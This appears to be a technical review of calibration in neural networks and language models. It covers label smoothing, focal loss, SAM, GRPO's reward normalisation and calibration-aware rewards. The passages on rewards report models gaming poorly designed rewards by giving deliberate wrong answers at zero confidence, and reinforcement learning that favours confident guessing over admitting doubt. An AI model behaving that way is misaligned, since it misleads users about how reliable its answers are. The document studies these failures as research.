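Label smoothing did nearly as well as temperature scaling on two of the three tasks, without a separate correction step. It also improved the translations, but the translation model had higher cross-entropy than with ordinary labels at every temperature tested. Smoothing therefore probably raised the refinement error, making the model worse at distinguishing likely continuations from unlikely ones.

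Distillation gave a clearer sign of lost information. It trains a small "student" network on the probabilities that a larger "teacher" assigns to each class. These probabilities can be more useful than the labels because they show which wrong classes an image resembles.

Müller and colleagues trained a teacher on handwritten digits with ordinary labels and dropout (randomly switching off units during training). Its error rate was 0.67%, and its student's was 0.74%. When they replaced dropout with label smoothing, the teacher's error rate fell to 0.59% but the student's rose to 0.91%.

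The proposed explanation is that smoothing gives every wrong class the same target. The network learns to place all training images of a class in a tight cluster, equally far from every other class, so its representation of a poodle picture is no longer closer to some other animals than to others.

They tested this by estimating how much information the difference between two logits carries about which of 600 training images, from two classes, the network was given. Identifying the image would take $\ln 600 \approx 6.4$ nats. With smoothing, the estimate fell late in training to slightly above $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$ nats, which is just enough to identify the class.

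### Penalties on logits

Label smoothing belongs to a larger family of methods that penalise large logits. Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, analysed this family for linear classifiers. With two classes, the loss on an example with margin $m$ is

$$\ell(m) = (1-\alpha)\ln(1+e^{-m}) + \alpha f(m),$$

where $f$ is a convex penalty that treats positive and negative values alike, such as $m^2$. Every example then has the same finite best margin. For $f(m) = m^2$ and $\alpha = 0.1$ it is about 1.1, which corresponds to a confidence of 75%.

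A linear model usually can't give every example exactly this margin, so training finds the weights that bring the margins as close to it as possible. Ordinary gradient descent on separable data instead keeps enlarging the smallest margins.

For normally distributed data, Beck and colleagues prove that the best weights point in the direction $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the inputs after multiplying each by its label of +1 or −1. This is Fisher's linear discriminant, a method from the 1930s. The proof uses the facts that multiplying the weights by a constant scales the mean and spread of the margins equally, and that for a given mean, a convex loss is lowest when the spread is smallest. The best direction therefore minimises the ratio of spread to mean, whatever the penalty.

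The strength $\alpha$ then affects only the length of the weights. Accuracy depends only on their direction, so it is the same for every positive $\alpha$, but confidence also depends on their length. Some value of $\alpha$ may calibrate the model, but the training loss does not identify it.

The change of direction can improve accuracy a lot. In an idealised case, one input direction determines the label and the others contain only noise. With any penalty of this kind, accuracy on new data is perfect as long as there are fewer input dimensions than training examples. Without a penalty, the model starts to fit the noise once there are more than half as many dimensions as examples.

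Beck and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the fixed features of a ResNet-18 to tell planes from cats. Accuracy jumped when they introduced a penalty and then levelled off as they strengthened it, roughly as the theory predicts. The theory does not cover networks that learn their features along with the classifier.

### Abstaining on uncertain inputs

Many applications use a model's confidence to decide when to abstain, which is called selective classification. A medical system, for example, might pass its least confident cases to a doctor. Selective classification depends only on how confidence ranks the inputs, so a method can improve ECE and still make selective classification worse.

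In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported that most methods for improving confidence estimates make misclassified inputs harder to detect. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) then studied label smoothing on larger tasks, changing only the smoothing parameter $\alpha$ between training runs. Every ResNet-50 they trained with smoothing had to reject nearly all ImageNet photographs to keep its error rate on the rest at or below 1%.

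Another test used networks trained only on photographs. It mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same kinds of object and accepted only the most confident tenth of the predictions.

| Smoothing $\alpha$ | ResNet-50, errors among accepted | ResNet-50, errors among accepted sketches | Vision transformer, errors among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 6.4% | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 5.2% | 17.8% | 2.9% |
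| 0.2 | 8.5% | 24.1% | 3.9% |
| 0.3 | 10.0% | 27.4% | 6.0% |

Xia and colleagues trace the damage to the gradient on the highest logit. Let $\pi$ be the true probability that the predicted class is correct, and $\hat p$ the network's confidence. The expected derivative is $\hat p - \pi$ with ordinary labels and $\hat p - (1-\alpha)\pi - \alpha/K$ with smoothed ones, so smoothing adds

$$\alpha\pi - \frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

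The second term is the same for every class, so it has no effect on the softmax probabilities. The first term lowers the top logit, by more when the prediction is more likely to be right. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the first term is 0.1 for a prediction that is certain to be right and 0.05 for one that is right half the time. If a network starts out equally confident in both, smoothing lowers its confidence more in the prediction that is certain to be right.

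A network that fitted the smoothed probabilities perfectly would still rank its predictions correctly, because $(1-\alpha)\pi + \alpha/K$ increases with $\pi$. The damage to the ranking therefore arises when the network fits some inputs better than others.

This argument is about gradients during training, so it does not prove that the ranking on new images must get worse, but the logits on new images support it. Among predictions with the same confidence, networks trained with smoothing had higher top logits on wrong answers than on right ones, while ordinary networks showed little difference.

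Xia and colleagues used this difference to repair the ranking. They divided each image's logits by a measure of their overall size and ranked the predictions by the largest result. This recovered most of the lost performance for smoothed networks and barely changed performance for ordinary ones. The smoothed networks' logits evidently still contained some information about likely errors that softmax discards.

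### Focal loss

Lin and colleagues introduced focal loss in 2017 for finding objects in images. It multiplies cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the correct label:

$$L_{\text{focal}} = -(1-\hat p_y)^\gamma \log \hat p_y$$

With $\gamma = 0$ this is ordinary cross-entropy. Mukhoti and colleagues, who proposed using it for calibration, show that the gradient on the last layer's weights equals the cross-entropy gradient times

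$$g(p,\gamma) = (1-p)^\gamma - \gamma\,p\,(1-p)^{\gamma-1}\ln p.$$

For $\gamma = 3$, this factor is about 1.29 when the correct label has a probability of 0.1, and 0.004 when it has a probability of 0.9. Training therefore moves faster than usual on badly fitted examples and almost stops on well-fitted ones.

Focal loss on a single label is minimized only when that label's predicted probability is 1, so unlike label smoothing, it slows the growth of confidence without stopping it. In the one-weight example with $\gamma = 3$, the weight eventually grows like $\frac14 \log t$ instead of $\log t$. At $t = 10{,}000$, the confidence is about 95%, compared with 99.99% for cross-entropy.

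Mukhoti and colleagues also prove that focal loss is at least as large as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the label to the prediction, minus $\gamma$ times the prediction's entropy. Minimising focal loss therefore tends to favour less certain predictions. However, focal loss is not a proper scoring rule, and the prediction that minimises it can be far from the true probability. If the true probability of one of two classes is 0.9, the expected focal loss with $\gamma = 3$ is lowest when the model gives that class a probability of about 0.65.

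The table gives the ECE from their experiments before and after temperature scaling. Label smoothing used $\alpha = 0.05$ and focal loss used $\gamma = 3$. The last row is for a two-class task, classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

| Network and data | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 17.52% → 3.42% | 7.81% → 4.01% | 5.13% → 1.97% |
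| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-100 | 20.98% → 4.27% | 12.89% → 7.52% | 4.15% → 1.25% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 4.35% → 1.35% | 2.96% → 1.67% | 1.48% → 1.42% |
| ResNet-50, Tiny-ImageNet | 15.32% → 5.48% | 15.23% → 6.51% | 1.87% → 1.87% |
| Tree-LSTM, film reviews | 7.37% → 2.62% | 4.84% → 4.11% | 16.05% → 1.78% |

Focal loss gave the best calibration on the image tasks before correction, and its accuracy was similar. On the film reviews it more than doubled the ECE, and the best temperature was 0.5, so the network was severely underconfident. One would expect this from the two-class calculation above.

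### Results after temperature scaling

Label smoothing looks worse after temperature scaling is applied to every network. In Mukhoti and colleagues' experiments, the network trained with label smoothing then had a higher ECE than the ordinary one in all 11 combinations of network and dataset.

Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021) studied this reversal in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*. With a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, the ECE before correction was 6.4% for cross-entropy, 2.7% for label smoothing and 3.0% for focal loss. After temperature scaling, cross-entropy had the lowest ECE at 0.95%, compared with 2.5% for label smoothing and 1.4% for focal loss. Cross-entropy was also best after histogram binning on all four of their datasets. They concluded that the regularised networks were better calibrated before correction but less "calibratable".

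They suggest that the penalties remove information about how hard each example is. To test this, they recorded the epoch from which the network always classified each training image correctly, assuming that it learns easy images first. With cross-entropy, the highest logits varied widely and partly separated the images learned early from those learned late. Label smoothing squeezed these logits into a narrow range with almost no separation. A correction that depends only on the logits can't restore the lost information.

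Wang and colleagues also tried the opposite of focal loss, giving more weight to examples that the network already fitted confidently. This generally made overconfidence worse before temperature scaling, but after scaling, the ECE on both CIFAR datasets was lower than with cross-entropy. On the house-number dataset, cross-entropy still had the lower ECE after scaling.

The evidence on focal loss is mixed, because Mukhoti and colleagues found that it beat cross-entropy after temperature scaling in 8 of 11 combinations. Part of the difference may come from how Wang and colleagues set the strength of each penalty. They chose the strength that gave the lowest ECE before correction, and another might have done better after correction. On CIFAR-100 they used $\gamma = 5$, which lowered accuracy from 64.6% to 60.4%. The two groups agree on label smoothing.

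### Orthogonalised gradients

If overconfidence comes from enlarging the weights, blocking updates that enlarge them might help. Hedges (2025), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent Improves Neural Calibration*, tested a method that removes from each layer's gradient the part that points along the layer's weights. The remaining part is perpendicular to the weights, so a small step turns them without lengthening them. The method then rescales this part to the gradient's original length.

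Hedges proved that training with a version without that last step approaches points where the remaining gradient is parallel to the weights. In a homogeneous network, only rescaling the weights could then lower the loss further, to first order. Rescaling changes the network's confidence but not its answers.

The measured effect was small. Hedges trained a ResNet-18 on 20 random subsets of CIFAR-10, each a tenth of the dataset. Accuracy was 75.2% with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and 75.3% with the new method. The ECE was 16.8% with SGD and 16.1% with the new method, which was not a statistically significant difference. With a WideResNet and five subsets, the ECE fell significantly, from 14% to 12%. After temperature scaling, both ResNet-18 versions had an ECE of 1.5%.

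The experiment is only weak evidence that growing weights matter little, because the weights ended up equally large with both methods. ResNet-18 also normally uses batch normalisation, which makes a layer's output insensitive to the scale of its weights. The gradient in such a layer is already perpendicular to the weights, so the method has little to remove. Margins can grow even when the weights change direction but not size.

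### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which had the lowest test ECE among the optimisers in Morosini and colleagues' ResNet-20 experiment, has a larger effect. Each update takes two steps:

$$\tilde\theta = \theta + \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\|\nabla L(\theta)\|}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\tilde\theta)$$

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) favours flat regions of the loss by computing each update in two steps. The first step moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The second computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights.

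In *Towards Understanding the Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained three networks on ImageNet. They compared sharpness-aware minimization with SGD on the ResNet and with AdamW on the vision transformers.

| Network | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, SAM | ECE, standard | ECE, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 77.3% | 3.39% → 1.80% | 1.52% → 1.54% |
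| ViT-S/32 | 65.0% | 69.2% | 9.11% → 2.63% | 3.04% → 1.18% |
| ViT-S/16 | 71.4% | 75.4% | 9.72% → 3.66% | 1.76% → 1.66% |

The arrows again show the effect of temperature scaling. Unlike label smoothing, SAM kept its advantage after temperature scaling. It also helped on damaged photographs, such as those with motion blur, where ViT-S/16 had an average ECE of 14.1% when trained with AdamW and 2.9% when trained with SAM.

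Tan and colleagues attribute this to an implicit bias towards uncertain predictions. They prove that, under a condition on the curvature of the loss, the shifted weights give the correct label a lower probability than the original weights do. They use this to derive a bound that resembles cross-entropy plus a bonus for entropy, similar to the bound for focal loss. They also propose a variant, CSAM, that gives less weight to confident examples in the second step. It lowered the ECE of the ResNet-50 further, to 1.18%.

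This explanation is probably incomplete. In the one-weight example, SAM computes the gradient at $w - \rho$, where it is larger than at $w$. The weight therefore grows slightly faster than with ordinary gradient descent, and the model still approaches certainty. In deep networks, SAM may help more by changing which patterns they learn, which would also explain the higher accuracy.

### Choosing the strength

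Except for orthogonalised gradients, these methods all have an adjustable strength, such as $\alpha$, $\gamma$ or $\rho$, and the best value depends on the data. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 3,000 to 40,000, the best strengths for label smoothing and focal loss fell as accuracy rose. Practitioners can't tell from the training loss how accurate a network will be on new images, so they have to choose the strength with held-out data, as they do with a temperature. The chosen strength can bring average confidence into line with accuracy, but it is the same for every input.

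*Class Adaptive Network Calibration* (Liu, Rony and colleagues, 2022) gives each class its own penalty weight, because some classes are harder to learn or have fewer examples. The method uses validation data to update these weights during training. It doesn't distinguish between examples within a class, so a clear photo and a blurry one, both labelled "shirt", get the same weight.

These methods can reduce overconfidence by changing the loss or the path the weights take during training, so overconfidence depends partly on both. But none of them adds evidence that the blurry photo might show a T-shirt. That evidence would have to come from similar training photos labelled "T-shirt", or from several people's labels for the same photo.

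## Why language models lose calibration in post-training

In a large text corpus, similar phrases continue in many different ways, so the corpus contains much of the evidence about probabilities that a single label lacks. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, are often well calibrated. Further training on instructions, preferences or rewards, called post-training, often makes them overconfident.

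### Pretraining on text seen about once

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining it learns to assign a probability to each possible next token, given the tokens before it. The loss for a text $y_1, \dots, y_N$ is the cross-entropy summed over its tokens,

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \hat p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}),$$

which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole text.

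Pretraining usually passes over most of the corpus about once, and developers work hard to remove duplicates, as Kalai and Vempala (2024) note in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Each batch is therefore mostly new text. Memorising one batch does little to lower the loss on the next, so the training loss stays close to the population loss. The network that Carrell and colleagues trained on fresh images was in the same position and stayed well calibrated.

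Developers' habits also help calibration. Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple point out in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that people who train language models watch the validation loss and stop before it rises. People who train image classifiers care more about the error rate, and often continue while the test loss gets worse.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a short argument that a low population loss brings a weak form of calibration. Let $A$ be the set of texts whose probability under the model exceeds some threshold. Multiply all their probabilities by a factor $s$, then rescale everything to add up to 1. The expected loss changes by

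$$-p(A)\log s + \log\bigl(s\,\hat p(A) + 1 - \hat p(A)\bigr),$$

where $p(A)$ is the share of real text that falls in $A$ and $\hat p(A)$ is the share of the model's own output that does. At $s = 1$ the derivative is $\hat p(A) - p(A)$. If 30% of the model's output but only 25% of real text falls in $A$, lowering $s$ slightly lowers the loss. At a minimum the two shares must agree, provided the model is flexible enough to make the change. This is the relabelling argument for proper losses, applied to whole texts.

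A model calibrated in this way can still state falsehoods. Suppose a fifth of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing implies that about a fifth of the birthdays in new text will be missing from the corpus. A calibrated model therefore has to give about a fifth of its probability to birthdays it hasn't seen, and nearly all of those it produces will be false, because nothing in its training data distinguishes the right date from the 364 wrong ones. Kalai and Vempala prove that the rate of such falsehoods is at least the share of facts that appear once, minus the model's miscalibration and some terms that are usually small.

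A model can beat this bound only by becoming a less calibrated predictor of text, for instance by producing "I don't know" more often than it appears in the corpus. The designer may therefore want some loss of calibration in this sense. This loss need not make the model overconfident in the answers it does give.

### Confidence in an open-ended answer

On a multiple-choice question, a model's confidence in an answer is the probability it gives to that answer's token (A, B, C or D). OpenAI's 2023 reliability diagrams for GPT-4 on such questions showed that the base model was well calibrated and that reinforcement learning made it less so.

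An open-ended question is harder, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer in different tokens. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. For mathematics they extracted the final answer by pattern matching, and for most other questions they used a second language model. If $B(z)$ is the group that response $z$ belongs to, the confidence for question $x$ is

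$$\max_k \; \Pr_{z \sim \hat p(\cdot \mid x)}\bigl[B(z) = k\bigr].$$

If 35 of the 50 responses amount to "Paris", the model's answer is Paris, with 70% confidence. The model is calibrated if, among questions with 70% confidence, the most common answer is right 70% of the time.

Pretraining scores tokens rather than meanings, so it isn't obvious that this confidence should be calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that it is calibrated exactly when the loss can't be lowered by multiplying the probability of every response in the most common group by a factor that depends only on the confidence, then rescaling. They conjecture that pretraining will already have made any such improvement that is easy for the model to learn.

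A language model has to make the adjustment one token at a time. For each candidate next token, let $g$ be the probability that the response will end up in the most common group, given the tokens so far and that candidate. To multiply the group's probability by $c$, the model must multiply each candidate's probability by $1 + (c-1)g$ and rescale.

Suppose the model answers "Paris" 70% of the time and "Lyon" 30%, but the loss would be lower at 60% and 40%. Multiplying the odds of "Paris" against "Lyon" by $c \approx 0.643$ would produce that change.

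| First token | Probability before | $g$ | Multiplier | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.35 | 1 | 0.643 | 0.30 |
| It's | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Lyon | 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

After "It's", the same rule lowers the chance of "Paris" from 70% to 60%, so the total is $0.30 + 0.50 \times 0.6 = 0.60$. To do this, the model needs a usable estimate of $g$ from the first token onwards. It only needs to represent how often it would give each answer, not which one is correct.

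Nakkiran and colleagues predict that a model will be calibrated when it has been trained with cross-entropy on similar data and the distribution of its answers is easy to predict from the question alone. The second condition should hold for simple factual questions but fail for chain-of-thought answers, in which the model writes out its reasoning first, because the final answer to a hard problem usually depends on the intermediate steps.

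### Calibration before and after post-training

More than 650 experiments tested the prediction on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Two of the four datasets contained mathematics problems (school-level in GSM8K and mostly competition-level in OpenMathInstruct), and the other two contained factual questions.

| Model | Answer in a word or a sentence | Chain of thought on mathematics |
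|---|---|---|
| Base | Nearly always well calibrated | Underconfident |
| After post-training | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct |

When the base models answered directly, their calibration did not depend on their size or accuracy. Even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated, although they got many answers wrong.

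The underconfidence in the last column comes partly from how the measure works. If 30 of 50 chains of reasoning reach the right answer and the other 20 reach various wrong ones, the confidence is 60%, but the most common answer may be right almost every time on questions like this.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the second part of the condition directly. They trained a small add-on to Qwen2.5 base models to output the distribution of the model's final answers immediately after reading a GSM8K question. Where the add-on did this well, the model tended to be well calibrated. The test doesn't require an answer key, so it can predict calibration on questions whose correct answers are unknown. But the evidence is a correlation on one dataset, and several steps of the theory remain conjectures.

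Published base and post-trained models can differ in many ways, so the most informative comparison is between three versions of one model, Mistral-7B: the base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and a version with supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO). Supervised fine-tuning trains on example responses with cross-entropy. DPO trains a model to favour the responses that people preferred, using a loss that is not proper. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. The change of objective is therefore a more likely cause than post-training as such.

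### A reward for correct answers

Much post-training now uses reinforcement learning. The model writes a response, a checker assigns it a reward, and training makes highly rewarded responses more likely. For mathematics and programming, the reward is commonly 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

Take a group of questions that a model can't tell apart, 70% of which have the answer A and 30% the answer B. If the model answers A with probability $s$, the expected reward is

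$$0.7s + 0.3(1-s) = 0.3 + 0.4s,$$

which is highest at $s = 1$. The expected log-probability of the correct answer, $0.7\log s + 0.3\log(1-s)$, is highest at $s = 0.7$. Reinforcement learning on this reward thus favours a model that always answers A, with a sampled confidence of 100% and an accuracy of 70%. The absolute-difference loss had the same effect on the blurry photo.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, changes the reward before using it. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and computes an advantage for each one from the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$:

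$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r) + \epsilon}.$$

Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. The constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. According to *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025), GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards maximises a rising function $h$ of the probability of a correct answer. With large groups and a negligible $\epsilon$, that function is $h(s) = 2\arcsin\sqrt{s}$. Since $h(s) + h(1-s) = \pi$, the objective for the group of questions above is

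$$0.7\,h(s) + 0.3\,h(1-s) = 0.4\,h(s) + 0.3\pi,$$

and the best value is still $s = 1$.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) describes this collapse onto a single answer as a common result of post-training. The collapse does no harm on a benchmark with one accepted answer per question, but it is a problem when a patient's pain and fever could mean either appendicitis or a kidney stone and a doctor needs to hear about both.

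### Guessing and abstaining

The same reward also favours guessing over admitting doubt. Kalai and colleagues compare two responses to a question that the model would get right with probability $p$. Answering has an expected score of $p$, while "I don't know" scores 0, so answering is better however small $p$ is.

They propose a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, with the threshold $t$ written into the instructions. Answering then has an expected score of

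$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. For thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 the penalties are 1, 3 and 9 points. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but their formula gives 3.)

On a hypothetical 100-question test, a model has a 95% chance of answering each of 60 questions correctly and a 20% chance for each of the other 40.

| Threshold | Penalty | Expected score, answering all 100 | Expected score, abstaining on the 40 |
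|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 65 | 57 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 30 | 54 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −40 | 48 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −250 | 30 |

If wrong answers aren't penalised, guessing adds eight correct answers and 32 false ones, and the score rises. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. They argue that a few specialised hallucination tests can't outweigh this, and that the main benchmarks should state a confidence threshold and penalise errors.

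Their argument shows what the scoring favours, but not how much of the overconfidence in actual models comes from developers' efforts to raise benchmark scores. Experiments that change only the reward provide more direct evidence.

### Adding a penalty for miscalibration

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They trained a model to state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 along with each answer, and used the reward

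$$R = a - (q - a)^2,$$

where $a$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the squared-error score that Brier proposed for weather forecasts.

It might seem that a model could do well under this reward by giving answers that are certain to be wrong, with a confidence of 0. A short calculation rules this out. If an answer is right with probability $p$, the expected squared error is $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, so

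$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

For any given answer, the best confidence is $q = p$. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

Damani and colleagues prove that other proper scores also work if they are bounded, with a suitable weight on correctness. The logarithmic score is unbounded, and it fails. In its place, the expected reward at the best confidence would be

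$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

At $p = 0.5$ this is −0.19, but a deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 scores 0. Giving the most likely answer scores higher only when $p$ exceeds about 0.65. A larger reward for correctness lowers this threshold but never removes it.

In the first experiment, the base model Qwen2.5-7B was trained on HotpotQA, a set of questions about short passages, with some of the relevant text removed. In the second, it was trained on mathematics problems. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence, both on the kind of question used in training and on other datasets.

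| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | ECE on six other datasets | Mathematics accuracy | Mathematics ECE | ECE on five other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Reward for correctness, separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.33 |
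| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The calibration term barely reduced accuracy and lowered the ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03. The ECE remained high on new kinds of questions, though lower than with the other methods. The model also sometimes assigned high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other.

The base model's ECE of 0.53 is compatible with the good calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues found in base models, because the two groups measured different things. Pretraining calibrates the probabilities a model assigns to pieces of text. When a prompt asks for a percentage, the model generates it as text, and the training corpus contains little evidence about how often this particular model is right.

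The correctness reward lowered the ECE on HotpotQA from 0.53 to 0.37, but only because accuracy rose. On the six other datasets, where the reward barely changed accuracy, the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. In both cases, the trained model's ECE equalled its error rate, which is the highest ECE an overconfident model can have.

Damani and colleagues also tested whether the improvement came from the reward or from the prompt, which asked the model to reason about its uncertainty. This prompt reduced the ECE of the correctness-trained model only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration term had an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA even without that reasoning, so most of the effect came from the reward. Puri and colleagues later extended the method so that the model gives several answers with a confidence for each, which also improved calibration.

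### Which rewards work

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared many rewards of this type in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. Each reward is $f(c)$ for a correct answer with stated confidence $c$ and $g(c)$ for a wrong one. They trained small models on mathematics and on a version of HotpotQA with passages missing. The table shows some accuracies for Qwen 2.5 (3B) on this version of HotpotQA, by difficulty.

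| Reward | $f(c)$ | $g(c)$ | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | $1$ | $0$ | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and squared error | $1-(1-c)^2$ | $-c^2$ | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and doubled squared error | $1-2(1-c)^2$ | $-2c^2$ | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log score | $1+\ln c$ | $\ln(1-c)$ | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Squared error only | $-(1-c)^2$ | $-c^2$ | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

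With squared error alone, accuracy fell to nearly zero, because a wrong answer with confidence 0 receives the highest possible reward. With the doubled penalty, the best expected reward is $p(2p-1)$, which is negative when $p$ is below ½. The reward therefore favours deliberate errors on hard questions, where the relative loss of accuracy was largest. Some of the trained models answered "Unknown" with confidence 0.

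A reward that satisfies every condition in Tan and colleagues' theory can still give poor results. Training with one such reward, which combines squared error and log score, gave 33% accuracy on easy problems from the mathematics dataset DeepMath, compared with 53% for the correctness reward.

They also connect the penalties of Kalai and colleagues to the reward of Damani and colleagues. Suppose a model's stated confidence $c$ determines whether it answers: it answers at every threshold $t$ below $c$ and abstains at the rest. If the thresholds have weights $2(1-t)$, the total score for a correct answer is

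$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-c)^2,$$

and the total for a wrong answer is

$$-\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = -c^2.$$

The squared-error reward uses exactly these values. Other weights give other valid rewards, some of which penalise overconfidence less than underconfidence of the same size. In the experiments, models trained with rewards that penalised overconfidence less tended to be more overconfident. The correctness reward, which does not penalise stated confidence, produced the most overconfident model on the mathematics dataset BigMath.

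### Dividing by the spread of rewards

A model trained with a proper reward can still become miscalibrated if the optimiser alters that reward. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of events with a random element, such as the result of a biological experiment. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, so its expected value was highest when the model gave the true probability. Training with GRPO still produced extreme overconfidence, because GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation.

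Let $p$ be the true probability that the outcome $a$ is 1, and let $r(\hat p, a)$ be the reward for predicting $\hat p$. Write $\mu_a$ and $\sigma_a$ for the mean and standard deviation of the reward over the model's predictions when the outcome is $a$. Without the division, the expected advantage of a prediction is proportional to

$$p\,\bigl(r(\hat p,1)-\mu_1\bigr) + (1-p)\,\bigl(r(\hat p,0)-\mu_0\bigr).$$

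With the division it is approximately

$$\frac{p\,\bigl(r(\hat p,1)-\mu_1\bigr)}{\sigma_1+\epsilon} + \frac{(1-p)\,\bigl(r(\hat p,0)-\mu_0\bigr)}{\sigma_0+\epsilon}.$$

Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and the model's predictions lie close to 0.7. The logarithm is steeper near 0.3 than near 0.7, so a small difference between predictions changes the reward more when the event fails to happen. The ratio of $\sigma_0$ to $\sigma_1$ is about 0.7 to 0.3. Dividing by these numbers shrinks the penalty for overconfidence relative to the reward for a correct prediction. The two outcomes then have weights in the ratio $0.7 \times 0.7$ to $0.3 \times 0.3$, and the update pushes predictions towards

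$$\frac{0.49}{0.49+0.09} \approx 0.84.$$

When the predictions reach 0.84, the same calculation gives a target of about 0.93, and when they reach 0.93, the target becomes about 0.97. If the predictions cluster around $m$ and $\epsilon$ is negligible, the odds of the target are the odds of $p$ times the odds of $m$. The target is therefore always higher than the current predictions when $p$ is above ½, so they drift towards 1, and they drift towards 0 when $p$ is below ½. The squared-error reward gives the same result.

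In their first experiment, Bereket and Leskovec created 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories and gave each category a randomly chosen probability. A minimal model picked one of 99 predictions, from 0.01 to 0.99, for each category. Training with GRPO pushed every prediction to 0.01 or 0.99. In the second experiment, they trained the language model Qwen3-4B on data from experiments that used CRISPR to reduce the activity of individual genes. The model had to predict whether each reduction would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in the cell.

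| Algorithm | ECE, artificial data | Accuracy, artificial data | ECE, CRISPR | Accuracy, CRISPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

RLOO and PPO, two other reinforcement-learning algorithms, do not divide by the spread of rewards. Accuracy barely differed between the four methods, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

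Here the optimiser penalises confident errors too little, as it does when DP-SGD clips gradients. In both cases the loss or reward favours the true probability, but a step added for another purpose changes the weight of some examples.

With more than two possible outcomes, the distortion need not be overconfidence. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, show that for large groups the division replaces the true probability $q(k)$ of outcome $k$ with a target proportional to

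$$\frac{q(k)}{\sigma_k + \epsilon},$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the reward when outcome $k$ occurs. Suppose three outcomes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reward varies twice as much when the first occurs as when either of the others does. The target becomes 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, which is flatter than the truth and has a different favourite. Other spreads would sharpen the distribution instead.

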